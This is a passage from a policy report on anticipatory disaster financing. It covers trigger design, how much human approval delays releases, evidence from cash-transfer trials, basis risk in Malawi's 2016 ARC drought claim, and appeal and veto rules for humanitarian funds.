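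The government's main choice comes when it buys the policy. In the model that Poole and colleagues built, it chooses how much of the cost of a drought to insure and the predicted chance of drought at which the policy pays. If φ is the predicted chance in a given year and φ* is the level that triggers a payout, then

q = Prob(φ > φ*)

and the policy pays once every 1/q years on average. Suppose drought strikes one year in five. A perfect forecast would be 0 in the four good years and 1 in the bad one, so a trigger level of 0.5 would produce a payout once in five years. A poor forecast might stay close to 0.2 every year. With such a forecast, a level of 0.1 would pay almost every year and a level of 0.8 almost never.

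A minister who picks a trigger level of 50 per cent can't know how often the policy will pay without knowing how good the forecast is. ARC should show the government how often each level would have paid in past years, and how many of those payouts would have come before a drought. The minister could then make a meaningful choice, with months to consider it.

The study assumes that early action during a drought is worth between one and two times its cost. At the lower end, even a small loss of value from delay can make the help worth less than it costs. For example, if seed is worth 1.2 times its cost when it arrives on time and loses a quarter of its value by arriving late, it is worth only 0.9 times its cost, even if the insurance paid out on a correct trigger.

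Poole and colleagues found that the product helps most where a government can't get forecasts, pay for early action or organise it. Those governments may also find it hardest to write an acceptable plan quickly. They suggest that ARC could pause the product to improve speed and test which actions work at different times. A less drastic option would be to start cover only once the parts of the plan that don't depend on the drought are ready, although that could leave a slow government without cover for a season.

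No policy paid out in the product's first year. The early-season policy that triggered in Malawi in 2024/25 appears to be the same product. It paid late, which suggests the warnings about delay were justified.

### The UN's disaster risk financing platform

On 12 November 2026, six UN agencies launched the UN Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. The members are OCHA, the World Food Programme, the Food and Agriculture Organization, UNICEF, the International Organization for Migration and the refugee agency UNHCR. According to the announcement in allAfrica's *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31* (2026), the agencies aim to secure access to more than US$3 billion in risk financing by 2030 to protect 75 million people, which works out to about US$40 a person.

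Before the launch, the World Food Programme's insurance specialists helped OCHA and UNICEF take out insurance to back their anticipatory action programmes. UNICEF's Gernot Laganda said the insurance would ensure that money was available "even in a year when several disasters come at once". CERF had hired a broker to look into insurance against the same risk.

The announcement doesn't name anyone who will confirm triggers or approve payouts. The agencies keep their "programmatic and operational independence", so each will probably keep using its own procedure to release money, with the insurer's contract determining what the agency gets back. The platform could then have two confirmations for one flood, one before the agency pays and another before the insurer does.

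The fund's release of money has to be fast, but the insurer's repayment can come later. Suppose CERF releases US$5 million on the day a river forecast crosses its threshold, and an insurer repays it six weeks later. Households receive their cash at the same time as they would without the insurance, provided CERF has enough money to wait for the repayment. A calculation agent could therefore take about a week, as AIR did after Melissa, without using any of the time between the forecast and the flood.

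The second confirmation probably needs to be more independent than the first. In the Bangladesh pilot, a Red Crescent-led team confirmed that the forecast had crossed the threshold, and the Red Crescent was also due to receive part of the money. CERF could accept this arrangement because it had agreed to pay for the work anyway. An insurer has more reason to object, and could ask an outside agent to repeat the check from stored forecasts after the release.

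The trigger in OCHA's policy also has to match those in the frameworks it backs. If it used a different index, CERF could pay for a flood and get nothing from the insurer. The fund would bear that basis risk, not the households it had already paid, but repeated losses would leave less money for the next season. Releases made at an official's discretion would be even harder to insure, for the same reason that reinsurers want fixed triggers from Start Ready. The agencies could insure only the releases started by a written trigger and pay for the rest from their own reserves.

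## Measuring what approval does to speed and to recipients

The World Bank published enough dates after Hurricane Melissa to show that Jamaica's calculation agent took nine days. Humanitarian funds seldom publish such a full timeline. They tend to give a single figure for speed, and each fund measures it between different start and end points.

### Splitting up the delay

Money passes through four intervals on its way from a forecast to a household:

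- Forecast to confirmation, from the hour a forecaster publishes a reading above the threshold until someone confirms it.
- Confirmation to release, until the fund commits the money. Any release approval or veto period falls here.
- Release to agency account, until the agency doing the work has the money.
- Account to household, until the household can spend it.

Approval doesn't always delay households by as long as it takes, because agencies can carry on working while an official decides. Let A be the length of the approval and S the time the agencies need for that other work. If payment has to wait for both, approval adds

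max(0, A − S)

Suppose an agency needs three days to phone households and check their mobile accounts. A six-hour approval adds no delay if staff make the calls in the meantime, but it adds six hours if they wait for the decision. The delay can be longer than six hours if approval comes too late for the last bank transfer before a weekend.

Agencies can do a lot before a forecast reaches the threshold for releasing funds. As the forecast for Hurricane Melissa in Cuba approached that threshold, WFP was already organising the transport of 280 tonnes of stored food to the east of the island, according to allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes*. A short approval would have delayed little of that work.

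To measure its own delay, a fund should record the hour each interval began and ended, the hour the hazard arrived, and whether agencies were working or waiting during the approval.

### What the published times cover

CERF's best-known times cover little more than the second interval. On 4 July 2024, CERF allocated US$6.2 million for floods in Bangladesh 16 minutes after the alert. That September, it released US$3.4 million for Nepal within six minutes of the trigger, according to CERF's *Turning the tide*. CERF's summary of its 2025 activations gives only one comparable time, for Cuba. CERF released US$4 million there on 24 October, within four minutes of the forecast reaching the thresholds and five days before landfall. Cuba's authorities are supposed to validate an activation, so either they did so within those four minutes or CERF started timing after they had finished.

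In all three cases the Emergency Relief Coordinator had approved the plan long before the alert. The minutes therefore measure how quickly CERF can act on a decision it has already made, not how long an official would need to decide whether to release the money.

The measured speed of a release can depend heavily on the starting date. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) dates the 2024 trigger in Bangladesh to 4 July in one passage and 18 June in another. The earlier date may be a readiness trigger or an error, but counting from it gives a release time of 16 days instead of 16 minutes.

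Sources also disagree about how long before the flood peak the money arrived. CERF (2026) says the Bangladesh money let agencies reach people five days before the peak, while Christian and colleagues date the first household payments to 4 July and the peak to 6 July, two days later. Sabina Yasmin, who lives in Sirajganj district, told CERF that her money came "on the day the water rose" and that she went to the market on a makeshift raft. The payment was still useful to her, but it came too late for her to get to the market before the flooding.

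CERF's averages are harder to interpret. CERF's *Climate Action Account* (2026) reports an average response time of one day for climate-related disasters in 2025 but doesn't define a response. According to CERF, the work it funds in sudden crises starts within 48 hours of a request on average, but agencies can start work days before a household receives anything.

The Red Cross fund's brochure tells donors that IFRC can approve a request within 24 hours and disburse the money in less than 72. The 2025 averages were much longer. IFRC (2026) reports 4.9 days from request to approval, and 10.6 days from the trigger date to approval for responses to disasters, so National Societies seem to have taken nearly six days to send in a request. Signing the project agreement then took another 14 days on average. If these averages cover the same operations and the steps follow one another, approval took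 about a fifth of the 25 days from the trigger date until a society could expect its money.

Signing the agreement for early action protocols took 41 days. Most of that time presumably falls before any warning, so it would delay a release only if the forecast crossed the threshold soon after the IFRC approved the protocol.

The same fund can be much faster with small sums. Before Hurricane Melissa, the Jamaica Red Cross received 80,000 Swiss francs under a new procedure for imminent disasters, and IFRC says the review, approval and transfer all happened within 24 hours. People still made that decision, which suggests that much of the usual delay comes from the paperwork around an approval.

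### Is approval or delivery slower?

The Bangladesh activation of 2020 has the fullest record. The forecast crossed the readiness threshold on 4 July, and CERF's confirmation letter followed within four hours, according to *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*. The activation trigger followed on 11 July. WFP then paid 23,434 households on 14, 15, 16, 18 and 30 July, as Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, report from its records. (*How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* has all the cash going out by 15 July, which those payment dates contradict.)

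Delivery after the second trigger took between three and 19 days, while the letter took four hours. WFP reached 38,000 of the 40,000 households on its lists by phone to check names, addresses and mobile accounts. More than half of those it paid got their money on the first date, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. The last group waited another 16 days, mainly because the checks took longer.

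In Nepal in 2022, even an instant release of funds could not have got cash to households before the flood peaked. Christian and colleagues date the trigger to 8 October and the peak to the next day. WFP started paying on 11 October, and over 90 per cent of households had their money within two weeks of the peak. Delivery took at least three days, so reaching households before the peak would have required an earlier trigger or a faster way to pay.

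Niger's drought scheme took longer still. Its satellite trigger activated in November 2021, but the government's monthly payments to 15,400 households began only in March 2022, according to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. The World Bank doesn't break down the four-month delay, some of which could have been spent waiting for approval. It says the design still gets help to people three to five months earlier than traditional aid.

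| Release | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERF, Cuba, 2025 | Forecast reaches thresholds | Release | 4 minutes |
| CERF, Nepal, 2024 | Trigger | Release | 6 minutes |
| CERF, Bangladesh, 2024 | Alert | Allocation | 16 minutes |
| CERF, Bangladesh, 2020 | Readiness trigger | Confirmation letter | Within 4 hours |
| Red Cross fund, Jamaica, 2025 | Start of review | Transfer to the society | Within 24 hours |
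| Red Cross fund, 2025 average | Request | Approval | 4.9 days |
| WFP, Nepal, 2022 | Trigger | First household payments | 3 days |
| WFP, Bangladesh, 2020 | Activation trigger | First and last household payments | 3 and 19 days |
| Government of Niger, 2021–22 | Trigger | First household payments | About 4 months |

Where officials have approved the plan in advance, delivery clearly takes longer than approval. A designer who wants to save days should start with lists of recipients, payment accounts and agreements between agencies. The agencies' partners may wait longest, because CERF pays UN agencies first and they pass the money on. *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* found that the wait was hard for small organisations with no reserves.

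When officials decide case by case, approval can easily be the slower step, as it was for American states that waited weeks for a disaster declaration. Anticipatory funds that still require full approval before releasing money rarely publish how long that approval takes.

IFRC doesn't report how many hours the newest activations of Red Cross protocols took. These were for wildfires in Chile in January 2026, and for cholera in Zimbabwe and a cyclone in Madagascar that February. IFRC has asked why activations have stayed at eight a year since 2022 even though it has approved many more protocols, and it expected an answer by mid-2026.

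### What the 2020 cash did in Bangladesh

Faster payment matters only if it helps the people who receive it. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021; final version 2026) was the first large study of whether it does so in a sudden flood.

Pople and colleagues could not randomise who was paid, so they compared 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment with 2,235 that missed out because of a restriction in the payment system. WFP had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, so households on WFP's lists without a working bKash account got nothing, even if they had an account with another company. Each payment was worth about two weeks of food spending. The researchers interviewed both groups by phone 10 to 12 weeks later.

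Children had eaten three meals the day before the interview in 80 per cent of unpaid households and about 84 per cent of paid ones. Life satisfaction rose from 2.0 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale. About 21 per cent of paid households had moved livestock to safety before the peak, compared with 17 per cent of unpaid households. The researchers found no significant effect on adults' diets at that stage, on borrowing or on money sent by relatives.

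Five months after the payments, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in paid households were eating better. Interviewers also asked this smaller sample of 1,441 households to recall the flood. Of the unpaid households, 29 per cent said an adult had gone a whole day without food, and paid households were 62 per cent less likely to report this. In the 2021 paper, the reduction was 36 per cent. Although people are unlikely to forget hunger of that kind, the estimate changed so much between versions that it is a weak basis for a cost-benefit calculation.

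The main concern about the design is that people with working accounts might have done better even without the cash. They had slightly more schooling, and nobody had surveyed their income or assets before the flood. Results were similar among respondents with no schooling, which reduces this concern. The study also compares early cash with no cash, so it doesn't measure what the same payment would have done a month later.

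The study does include an estimate of the effect of receiving money one day earlier relative to the flood's peak. The flood peaked on different dates in different villages, so households paid on 14 July received their money anywhere from many days before the local peak to some days after it. Each extra day of lead time improved children's meals by 0.015 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.011. The effect on meals amounts to an increase of about 0.6 percentage points in the share of households whose children ate three meals.

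A fund shouldn't rely heavily on that number. Six of the eight outcomes tested showed no effect, and the other two results were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also depends on places where the river rose later, which may differ in other ways. In the abstract of a 2024 draft, Pople and colleagues highlighted the value of acting a day earlier, but they left it out of the published abstract.

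The results for households paid on 30 July are another reason for caution. If each day of delay reduced the benefit by 0.015 standard deviations, being paid 16 days after the 14 July group would reduce it by 0.24, more than twice the effect of the cash on children's meals. The measured loss was 0.018, and the margin of error makes a loss above about 0.10 unlikely. The households paid on 30 July also did less to prepare than those paid on 14 July, as one would expect when the money comes so late, though that gap could be chance. By October, the late payment had made little difference to the main outcomes.

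### Early money against late money

Randomised trials provide better evidence on timing. Christian and colleagues randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive money either within days of the flood or later. The later group waited about six weeks in Nepal and one month in Bangladesh. Both groups received the same amount, US$115 per household in Nepal and US$41 in Bangladesh. The first survey covered 6,933 households.

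While the later group waited, households that had received cash early scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet, though this result was borderline. They scored 6.8 per cent lower on an index of how much households coped by eating less or worse food. Their anxiety and depression were 0.10 standard deviations lower, and their life satisfaction was 0.18 higher. In Bangladesh, where the researchers asked about money in that round, early recipients had borrowed US$9 less and saved US$3 more.

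These differences disappeared once both groups had their cash. The late payment could have let the second group catch up, or the effect of the early payment could have worn off. Evidence from a third group in Bangladesh, still unpaid at that point, suggests the second group caught up, because early recipients were still eating better than the unpaid group about six weeks after getting their cash. Early payment therefore helped recipients while the others waited and left them no worse off afterwards, but it gave them hardly any lasting advantage over people paid late.

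On these results, if approval takes a day, a household loses roughly one day of eating slightly better and worrying less. That is a modest loss for someone who has the money by the end of the week. It would be larger if the delay kept the household from doing something it can only do before the flood, such as moving animals. The trial can't show how much larger, because recipients in Nepal got their early cash after the peak and those in Bangladesh only about two days before it.

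Burke, Balana and Clingain (*Acting before disaster strikes*) also randomly assigned households in north-east Nigeria to receive cash either before a flood or after its peak. Households paid early took more precautions, invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful ways of coping. They received US$400, nearly ten times the payment in Bangladesh, so the size of the transfer may explain these results as much as its timing.

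*The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of drought aid in Niger. Large payments before the lean season, the hungry months before harvest, improved welfare and mental health more than the usual aid during it. The advantage disappeared after the lean season, and the earlier timing had no discernible effect on livelihoods. A government there could probably spend a week on approval without losing much of the benefit, as long as the money still arrived before the lean season.

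Some results are weaker. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters*, Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert (2025) studied payments to Mongolian herders before a severe winter and detected no significant effect across the full sample. Herders who started with small herds benefited and had more animals about seven months later. Christian and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which shifting paid public work from the harvest to the lean season did not improve food security.

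Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?*, written by two Mercy Corps researchers, concludes from these trials that modest payments before moderate floods mostly bring relief sooner, while large payments can protect assets if people have something they can do in time. It mentions the Mongolian gains but omits the null result for the full sample, which makes the evidence that payments can protect assets look stronger than it is.

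The same article describes research in Somalia in which a lump sum paid before a drought reduced livestock losses but instalments did not. If a scheme releases money in stages so that someone can review it halfway, agencies can receive their preparation budget first and the rest later without harming anyone, but splitting the payment to households may remove the intended benefit.

### Automatic release against approved release

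These trials varied when households got their money, but none varied whether an official had to agree to the release. No published study appears to have done so, though supporters of automatic triggers sometimes cite these trials as evidence against human approval.

Bangladesh in 2020 shows how the two comparisons get mixed up. The cash came about 100 days sooner than CERF-funded cash had after the 2019 flood. The Center for Global Development credits this to pre-arranged finance and data-based triggers, which removed the delay of raising money. WFP also had a written plan and lists of households. If an official had taken one day to approve the payment, with everything else unchanged, the cash would still have come about 99 days sooner.

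The release may not have been fully automatic. According to *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*, the Resident Coordinator could pause it after the forecast had crossed the thresholds, but the procedure in the 2020 agreement did not include this power. Either way, the same rule applied to households with and without a working account, so comparing the two groups can't show the rule's effect.

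The Red Cross fund's change of procedure in June 2025 is closer to a test of how approval affects speed. The fund introduced an approval step based on eligibility and compliance, along with cash advances and shorter forms. In Africa, the average time from disaster to approval fell from 12.4 days in 2024 to 3.2 in 2025, according to IFRC. But several things changed at once, and there was no comparison group. The African figure is also hard to reconcile with the global average of 10.6 days. Africa received just over half of all allocations, so the other regions would have had to average nearly 19 days.

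A proper test would keep the money, plan, threshold and recipients the same and vary only the approval. Researchers would have to randomise whole releases, because one decision covers every household in a release. They would have to follow false alarms as well as real floods. They would also have to count households whose release the official refused, because looking only at approved releases would measure the delay but miss the harm from wrong refusals.

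A trial of approval would struggle to find enough releases. Suppose approval adds one day on average and release times typically vary by two days either way. A trial would then need about 63 releases in each group, or 126 in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Anticipation Hub counted 146 activations worldwide in 2025. Some schemes could supply several releases, such as the CERF framework in the Philippines, which has separate triggers for three regions. Detecting the effect on households would be much harder. If getting aid a day earlier improves a household outcome by 0.015 standard deviations, each group would need about 70,000 households, and more once the trial allowed for neighbours being hit by the same flood. It makes more sense to measure how many days approval adds, and to estimate the effect of each day on households from trials that vary when aid arrives.

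Researchers also can't choose when a trigger activates. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) describes how the International Rescue Committee spent six months and about US$112,000 preparing to pay 1,300 households in Turkana, Kenya, but the forecast never reached the threshold. A trial that relied on a few such schemes could easily end with no activations to compare.

A cheaper design would let every release go out automatically while an official separately recorded whether and when they would have approved it, before anyone knew whether the disaster had come. If 30 per cent of a year's 146 activations were false alarms, the roughly 44 cases would be enough to estimate, to within about 15 percentage points, the share an official would have stopped. The same records would show how many justified releases the official would have refused. Officials may judge differently when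 nobody can blame them for the result, so real approvers would probably be somewhat more cautious than this exercise suggests.

The largest study under way, *What is the value of early response?*, is a registered trial in several Sahel countries. It varies the timing of cash during drought, so it won't settle how human approval affects speed and recipients. It could still help a fund estimate how much delay harms recipients if it also recorded who approved each payment and how long they took.

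## Handling missed disasters and false alarms

Human review can prevent some false alarms and missed events, but others come from chance or from a faulty model.

### Bad luck and bad models

Thompson and Gibbins divide basis risk into Type I, which is bad luck when the forecast probability was sound, and Type II, which is model error that makes the probabilities wrong.

If a fund releases money at a 75 per cent chance of flooding, about one release in four is likely to be a false alarm, so two in eight does not indicate a fault. The share will be lower if the forecast often jumps well past the threshold, say from 60 to 90 per cent. The same threshold also leads to missed floods. If the forecast peaks at 40 per cent on ten occasions, the fund releases nothing, but about four floods will occur.

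A fund can't tell bad luck from a bad model after only a few releases. Two of the Red Cross's first five simplified protocols to activate did so on false alarms, but triggers that are right 75 per cent of the time would produce at least two false alarms in five activations 37 per cent of the time. To tell such a trigger from one that is right only half the time, a fund needs about 23 releases. Ten or more false alarms among them would be reason to suspect the model, because the better trigger would produce that many only 4 per cent of the time and the worse one about 80 per cent of the time. Detecting a smaller error, such as a trigger that is right 65 per cent of the time instead of 75, takes about 125 releases.

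A framework that pays once every three to five years would need roughly 70 to 115 years to reach 23 releases. The Red Cross fund has about eight activations a year, so it could reach 23 in three years and then compare the number of disasters its triggers predicted with the number that occurred. However, this would test the triggers as a group, so one bad model could go unnoticed among several good ones.

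Designers can learn faster from forecasts that didn't trigger a release of money. For example, they can check whether floods followed about 30 per cent of the forecasts in which a model gave a 30 per cent chance of flooding, as long as they don't count several days' forecasts of one flood as separate cases. Few schemes seem to do this. Thompson and Gibbins's interviews and survey suggest that funds don't routinely test how well forecasts predict the quantity that triggers the money, and often choose a forecast because it is available and its provider has a good reputation.

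The review formula implies that a person who reviews single releases can't correct errors caused by bad luck without information that the forecast lacks. They also can't correct a badly calibrated model one release at a time, because refusing an occasional release leaves the others just as unreliable. Someone has to revise the model or raise the threshold. A reviewer who spots a wrong input can still report it to the people who run the model.

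Insurers can tolerate bad luck because it averages out over many contracts, and they can limit model error by changing the model when they renew a contract. Households can't average out their losses. Harris and Cardenes (2020), in *Basis risk in disaster risk financing for humanitarian action*, likewise point out that lives saved next year don't make up for lives lost this year.

Some disasters fall outside what the contract or model covers. Flash floods in 2014 cost the Solomon Islands an estimated 9.2 per cent of GDP, but the country's policy covered only tropical cyclones and the storm was a tropical depression. The government later left the insurance scheme. In Jamaica, floods in May 2017 caused US$400 million of damage, but CCRIF's model estimated only US$100 million, partly because it left out farm losses. That estimate was too low for a payout. A reviewer who checked either result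 against the contract would have found nothing to correct, so governments need to look for such gaps before they buy a policy.

### Malawi's drought claim

In 2015 Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC) for the coming farming season. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, gives the premium as US$4.7 million in some passages and US$5 million in another. The policy would pay if ARC's model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people, at a response cost above US$58.58 million. Reeves calculates that ARC would then pay about 27 per cent of the cost above that level, up to US$30 million.

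A severe drought followed, and Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May a national assessment supported by UN agencies found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594 people, which was too low for ARC to owe Malawi a payout. All of them were in two central districts, although field studies had found the south worst affected.

ARC confirmed to ActionAid that it had no set process for reviewing such a decision. After protests in the media and from civil society groups, the government raised the matter with ARC. Accounts of what followed differ. A senior official told Reeves that ARC's secretariat had refused to review the result, so the government had to make its case to the board. In September the finance minister told a newspaper that the two sides had agreed on US$4 million, which sounds like bargaining. ARC said it hadn't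 negotiated and had only agreed to change the crop in the policy.

According to African Risk Capacity (2016), the insurer first checked the model as Malawi had set it up and found that it had performed as expected. The satellite rainfall data also agreed with rain gauges. ARC then surveyed households with researchers from a Malawian university and found that many farmers had switched to 90-day maize, which Reeves says made up about 60 per cent of the crop. The model was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow. Faster-growing maize has less time to recover from a dry spell, and the timing of that season's rain was particularly bad for it. Correcting the growing period alone raised the estimate to about 2 million people.

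ARC announced on 14 November that it had amended the policy and would pay about US$8.1 million once it had approved the government's spending plan. The money arrived in January 2017. In its plan for the insurance, Malawi had assumed a payout in May 2016, so that food distribution could start by August.

### ActionAid's criticism and the insurer's response

The payment covered about 2 per cent of an estimated US$395 million response, and ActionAid called it too little and too late. Reeves described the model as a "black box" that even government experts struggled to understand, and found faults beyond the choice of maize. The model left out the effect of a poor harvest on food prices. It also compared the season's rain with the median of the previous five seasons, most of them dry, so rainfall looked below normal in only two districts.

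Reeves also argued that insurance was the wrong tool. He cited a cost-benefit study, done at ARC's request, which concluded that a regular budget is better than insurance for losses expected at least once every five years. Malawi did not renew the policy.

ARC replied that its model was robust and that the crop data was at fault. Lars Thunell, who chaired the insurance company's board, said the case showed the need to check national input data more carefully. Distinguishing errors in the model from errors in its inputs is useful to the people who maintain the model, but a government needs both to be right. In Thompson and Gibbins's terms, the mistake about maize was a model error.

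The remaining gap between 2 million and 6.5 million people doesn't show that the corrected model was wrong, because the national assessment counted hunger from all causes, while the policy covered only drought. ARC also said that the same insurance would have paid US$15.6 million for the previous season, nearly twice the eventual payout, even though less than half as many people (2.8 million) needed help then. That difference is harder to explain, but the US$15.6 million figure probably predates the crop correction, which might have changed it.

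ARC had also tested the maize assumption earlier in the dispute. Changing it raised the estimate, but not enough to trigger a payout. The later test, with the university's data, did trigger one. In *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness*, a five-day World Bank review that ARC requested, Bavandi (2017) warned that some combinations of inputs could cause large, unexpected swings in the model's estimated losses, and recommended listing the three or four most influential inputs for each country. With such a list in 2015, officials would have known which assumptions to check most carefully.

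### Did human review work in Malawi?

People found an error, and Malawi received money it wouldn't otherwise have had. But they took about six months to find the error, and the payment came roughly eight months later than planned. People had also introduced the error, since ARC and the government had agreed on the maize variety before the season.

The size of the error also drew attention to it, since the national assessment was more than 300 times the model's estimate. If the model had estimated that 1.2 million people were affected, Malawi would still have received nothing, but there might have been no outcry and no survey. And a government has no reason to report an error that pays it too much.

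Release approval would have made no difference, because there was no release to approve. Asking farmers before the harvest what they had planted would have been more useful. Nobody would have known yet which answer led to a payout, so neither side could have influenced the result to its advantage. Malawi's case therefore supports checking inputs during the season and having a quick way to correct them afterwards.

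Reeves reports that Germany, one of ARC's main funders, opposed setting a precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions hadn't been met. This concern is reasonable because ARC had passed more than half of its US$192 million of drought risk for that policy year to reinsurers. They had agreed to cover the original policies and may not accept one that ARC amends after the drought.

### An appeal with a deadline

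An appeals procedure agreed in advance would avoid that kind of negotiation. Harris and Cardenes propose monitoring other indicators alongside the main model, with a review panel to examine differences and an arbitrator to settle disputes. The contract could also set deadlines, such as 14 days after the result for a government to identify an input it believes is wrong, and 30 days for the panel to check it. An appeal against a result in mid-May 2016 would then have ended around the end of June, leaving about a month to get the money to Malawi before August. Thirty days is tight for household surveys, but the panel would only need to find out what maize farmers had planted.

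The contract also needs a rule for when the panel misses its deadline. If the original result stands, the insurer gains from delay. The insurer could instead pay a small fixed advance and deduct it from the next payout if the appeal fails.

Governments could abuse an appeal by changing the model's inputs until one change produces a payout. Bavandi selected 15 to 20 inputs to test for each of three countries, and a government that can try them all after a bad season has a good chance of finding one that helps. The government should therefore have to name the input it disputes and present its evidence before anyone reruns the model.

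Appeals also cost money, because buyers will normally appeal only when they receive too little. If a policy pays out one year in five and successful appeals add one payout every 20 years, the insurer pays a quarter more often and will probably raise the premium. Letting the insurer appeal on the same terms would reduce the increase but make payouts less certain for the government.

The evidence can be manipulated. Thompson and Gibbins describe how a private storm chaser's readings significantly influenced the air pressure estimates for Hurricanes Odile and Patricia, on which payouts from Mexico's catastrophe bonds depended. An insurer or a government could send its own observer and report only the readings that help its case. Contracts can prevent this by listing which data sources an appeal may use.

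### Start Ready's fund for missed disasters

Start Network's handbook describes how members can claim the money that Start Ready sets aside for disasters its models miss:

1. Before the year's cover begins, the Start Ready committee decides how much to set aside.
2. If a hazard is forecast or strikes but the model stays below its threshold, members in the country contact the network and fill in a claim form, with help from staff if they need it.
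3. The claim must show that the event was as severe as those the cover was meant for, and that the model failed to detect a hazard it was supposed to cover.
4. The committee decides whether the model made an error and whether to release money.
5. Agencies that receive money report on how they used it within 30 days of finishing the work.

The handbook gives examples of claims that would and wouldn't qualify.

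| What happened | Eligible? |
|---|---|
| A crop model used the wrong growing season for cassava and missed a drought | Yes |
| A large river flood struck, but the model had predicted no crisis | Yes |
| A heatwave model predicted no crisis, but satellite data and local forecasters expect a heatwave within ten days | Yes |
| A flash flood struck, but the model covers only river floods | No |
| A cyclone grew stronger than forecast, and the money released wasn't enough | No |

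Malawi's maize error closely resembles the cassava example, so a similar claim would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a claim for the river flood would, because one missed flood can be bad luck. If the model had given a 40 per cent chance of flooding, the committee couldn't tell from that flood alone whether the model was wrong. A fund like this will therefore pay for some misses that were bad luck, as well as those caused by errors.

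Paying for every missed disaster would be expensive. The invented pool described earlier holds £2 million and promises £1 million to each of five countries. If each country has a disaster one year in four and the trigger misses a third of them, paying in full for the missed ones would cost about £420,000 a year on average, or a fifth of the pool. Setting aside a fixed sum for missed disasters limits this cost, and the reinsurer can still price the main pool by its trigger, but the money may run out before a claim late in the year.

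Members also have an interest in the outcome, since they make the claims and may receive the money. In the heatwave example, nothing has happened yet, so the committee can judge the claim only by forecasts, and members can pick the most alarming one. Members should have to name their alternative forecasts when they apply for cover. The committee would also need to answer quickly, ideally within the 24 hours that Start Ready allows for its ordinary threshold check.

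The process for false alarms is simpler. Start Ready counts money as spent once it is released, even if a cyclone weakens or a dam prevents the predicted flood. Members in the country decide whether to return what is left, and need approval only if they want to spend it outside the agreed plan. This avoids disputes during a response, but gives agencies little reason to return anything. The network could ask agencies to report unspent money soon after the hazard was due.

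### Overrides and vetoes

The heatwave claim shows how a fund can activate a plan below its threshold and still keep the threshold for ordinary releases. Without limits, officials could override the threshold whenever a forecast came close, and it would have little effect. A separate budget restricts how often they can do this. The fund should also publish the forecast and the reason for each override, so that it can later compare these releases with those made by the trigger. If overrides account for a large share of its releases, it should reconsider the threshold.

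The short list of reasons for a veto could include a false gauge reading or a fraud investigation. It shouldn't include doubt about whether the flood will be serious, because that would let an official reconsider odds that the fund has already accepted.

Vague reasons for a veto are easy to abuse. An official could cite "security" to keep money from an opposition district. The official should have to state the evidence in writing, and the veto should lapse after a day unless someone outside the government confirms it. The veto should also block no more money than necessary. If investigators suspect one agency, the fund can pay the others and route the suspended share through one of them.

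Thompson and Gibbins also report that some practitioners want a way to stop a plan when new information changes the outlook. A rule can do this without giving anyone a veto. For example, the fund might start work when the chance of flooding reaches 75 per cent and stop if it falls below 40 per cent. If both thresholds were 75 per cent, a forecast that moved from 76 to 74 and back would start the work, halt it and restart it within days.

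### Limiting the cost of a false alarm

Releasing money in stages reduces the loss from false alarms without anyone having to predict which forecasts will fail. Suppose that on 12 occasions the forecast chance of flooding reaches 50 per cent, and six floods follow. The chance then rises to 75 per cent in eight of the 12 cases, including all six that end in floods.

A fund that releases US$5 million each time at 50 per cent spends US$30 million on false alarms. Waiting for 75 per cent cuts that to US$10 million, but agencies start later. If the fund releases US$1 million at 50 per cent and the other US$4 million at 75 per cent, agencies can still start early, and false alarms cost US$14 million, less than half the original US$30 million.

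This calculation assumes that every flood passes both levels in time for agencies to use the first payment. In Bangladesh's records, three of the five severe floods came without the earlier warning, so the later trigger must be able to release the full amount by itself.

Thompson and Gibbins suggest checking which staff are available and sharing information as early "low regrets" work, and delaying shelters and evacuations until confidence is higher. They also think a new scheme will usually do better with a simple trigger, because people need to understand it before they trust it.

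Graded insurance payouts work similarly, since a buyer whose result falls just below one level loses only part of the money. They limit the harm from small errors but wouldn't have protected Malawi, where the first estimate was about 1 per cent of the corrected one.

### The Turkana programme that never paid out

Preparing to act costs money even if the trigger is never met, as in the International Rescue Committee's programme in Turkana. An eight-person team spent six months assessing needs, registering 1,300 households and monitoring government forecasts for drought or flood. Labeille and Kirby ask whether the cost of about US$112,000 was wasted or was worth paying for the option to act.

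The programme released no money and, by the team's account, no disaster came, so the trigger was correct and this was neither a false alarm nor a missed event. The team had spent about US$86 a household to be able to pay people quickly if the forecast had been worse.

Whether that was a good price depends largely on how long the preparation stays useful. If such a trigger is met one season in four and the team has to repeat the preparation every season, it costs about US$345 a household for every payout, more than most of the cash payments in the schemes described so far. If the team instead keeps its lists and spends a fifth of the original cost on updating them each later season, the cost falls to about US$138.

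Some programmes save money by waiting for a long-range forecast of trouble before they prepare. That may suit drought, but a flood can arrive before staff finish registering people. Programmes can also get more from the same spending by using the registration lists for ordinary aid, if households agree to this when they register.

If donors judge a programme like this by its payouts, staff have a reason to lower the threshold the next season. Donors could instead fund preparation from a separate budget and judge it by whether the system works. A test payment of a dollar or two to each of the 1,300 households would show how many the team could reach.

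## Giving the reviewer a check that works

A short list of grounds for a veto limits the harm a reviewer can do, but the reviewer still has to notice when one of those grounds applies. Nobody appears to have tested how well people notice this when reviewing releases of disaster funds. The closest evidence is about judges, child-protection workers and company forecasters, who can all overrule a model.

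### Do people improve on the models they oversee?

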